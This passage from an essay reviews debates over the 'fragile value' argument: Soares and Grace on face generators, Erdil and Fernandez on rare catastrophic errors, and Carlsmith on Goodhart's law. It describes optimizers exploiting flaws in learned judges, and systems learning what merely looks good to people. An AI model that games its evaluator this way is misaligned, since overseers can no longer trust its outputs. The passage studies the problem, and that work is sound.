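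The participant who favoured conditioning claimed that diffusion models avoid the problem no matter how hard they are pushed. The guidance results contradict this, since very strong guidance lowered the pictures' ImageReward scores. The same participant noted a similar effect in planning with diffusion models, where giving the judge more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

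Soares's defender granted that staying close to typical outputs prevents nightmarish pictures, but thought it a poor fix for planning because it sacrifices quality for typicality, and the best plans may resemble nothing anyone has done before. The defender predicted that a guided diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to make a good face, but nobody in the thread tested this. The reply was that a planner could train on its own plans and so come to treat new ones as ordinary, and that people manage to plan unusual futures too.

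### Erdil and Fernandez on the cost of rare errors

Fernandez also discussed the essay with Ege Erdil, in a conversation they later let a listener publish. Fernandez found Grace's argument about values convincing, even though he put the chance that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe at 60% or 70%, perhaps higher. Erdil was less worried than Grace but thought her arguments poor.

Erdil asked whether anyone would connect the face generator to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer and trust the result. The faces it usually makes look right, but that only shows good average performance when the stakes are low. If it makes a bad face once in a quadrillion tries, the error does no harm and engineers can correct it. When a single mistake could be catastrophic, there may be no chance to correct it, so good average performance puts no limit on the damage.

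He gave examples from other fields. Researchers trained a classifier to predict a property of proteins, then searched for the protein it rated highest, and got garbage. If engineers stop training a GAN's discriminator but keep training the generator, the generator eventually produces pictures that exploit a defect in the discriminator and look plainly wrong to people. Once AlphaGo, which was trained only to win at Go, is far ahead, it plays moves that are useless as advice to a person.

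Fernandez replied that an error rate of one in a million would still be very good news. He had expected most superintelligent systems to aim at a worthless future from the start, and he found occasional bad actions among good ones much less frightening. Erdil answered that many such systems would make many decisions. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a million independent decisions at that error rate have a 63% chance of including at least one error.

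Fernandez then proposed training a model to rate possible futures, giving a high rating only when people are confident that a future is good and a low one when they are unsure or disagree. He said he would be fairly happy if the model learned this as well as generators have learned faces. Erdil objected that an optimizer could find futures about which people are confident but wrong.

Both accepted that people are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a human face but much worse judges of whether a future or a plan is good. Almost nothing can look like a face to everyone and fail to be one, but training on people's judgements of futures or plans could teach a system what looks good to them. Fernandez concluded that the main problem had moved from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot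 check it. Erdil agreed that this was an obstacle but still thought fragility mattered, because a powerful optimizer pushes a slightly wrong goal very far.

Neither side of this argument needs a claim about the mode of a face generator. The case for Soares rests on selection, because a system that searches widely for the option it rates highest will find the worst errors in its ratings, even if its samples look perfect. The best case for Grace leaves out the zero-input face and rests on three claims: learned models capture complicated concepts without dropping whole parts of them, people can correct errors that show up in use, and developers can build systems that sample or search only a little. The remaining dispute is over how large the rare errors are and how hard future systems will search.

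### Fragile value and other people

In an essay in his series on AI and control, Joe Carlsmith sets out the general argument for fragile value and tests it on people. The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. A slightly wrong standard of value may agree with the right one over a limited range of options, the argument goes, but an extreme optimizer searches a far larger range, where the agreement breaks down. Judged by the right standard, the option it picks is then no better on average than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

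Welleck and colleagues' language model, compared before and after unlikelihood training, is a small-scale example of how two systems can agree on ordinary cases but differ in their most probable outputs. StyleGAN provides some evidence for the opposite view, because networks trained separately on the same photographs produced similar average faces. But an average face lies at the centre of what a network has learned, so this similarity may not extend to the extremes that an optimizer looks for.

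Carlsmith does not think the argument proves that a standard has to be exactly right, and he says the argument's supporters need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. In the made-up case with Gaussian errors, the agreement never breaks down, because the true value of the top-rated option keeps rising with the number of options, at half the rate of its rating.

He also points out that the argument isn't limited to machines. Some of his friends would accept a future of one endlessly repeated pleasure, or of life inside a perfect simulation, both among Yudkowsky's examples of a future that has lost its value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme the first theory recommends a universe full of bliss and the second an empty one. By the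 same reasoning, a person would have to distrust everyone else, and even their own later self after a book or a love affair had slightly changed their values.

Carlsmith calls the idea that people might come to agree after enough reflection a convenient empirical claim that nobody has defended. He thinks very many people with such power would bring about a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, slightly different values are not always fatal under strong optimization, and the reasons this holds for people might also apply to some AI systems.
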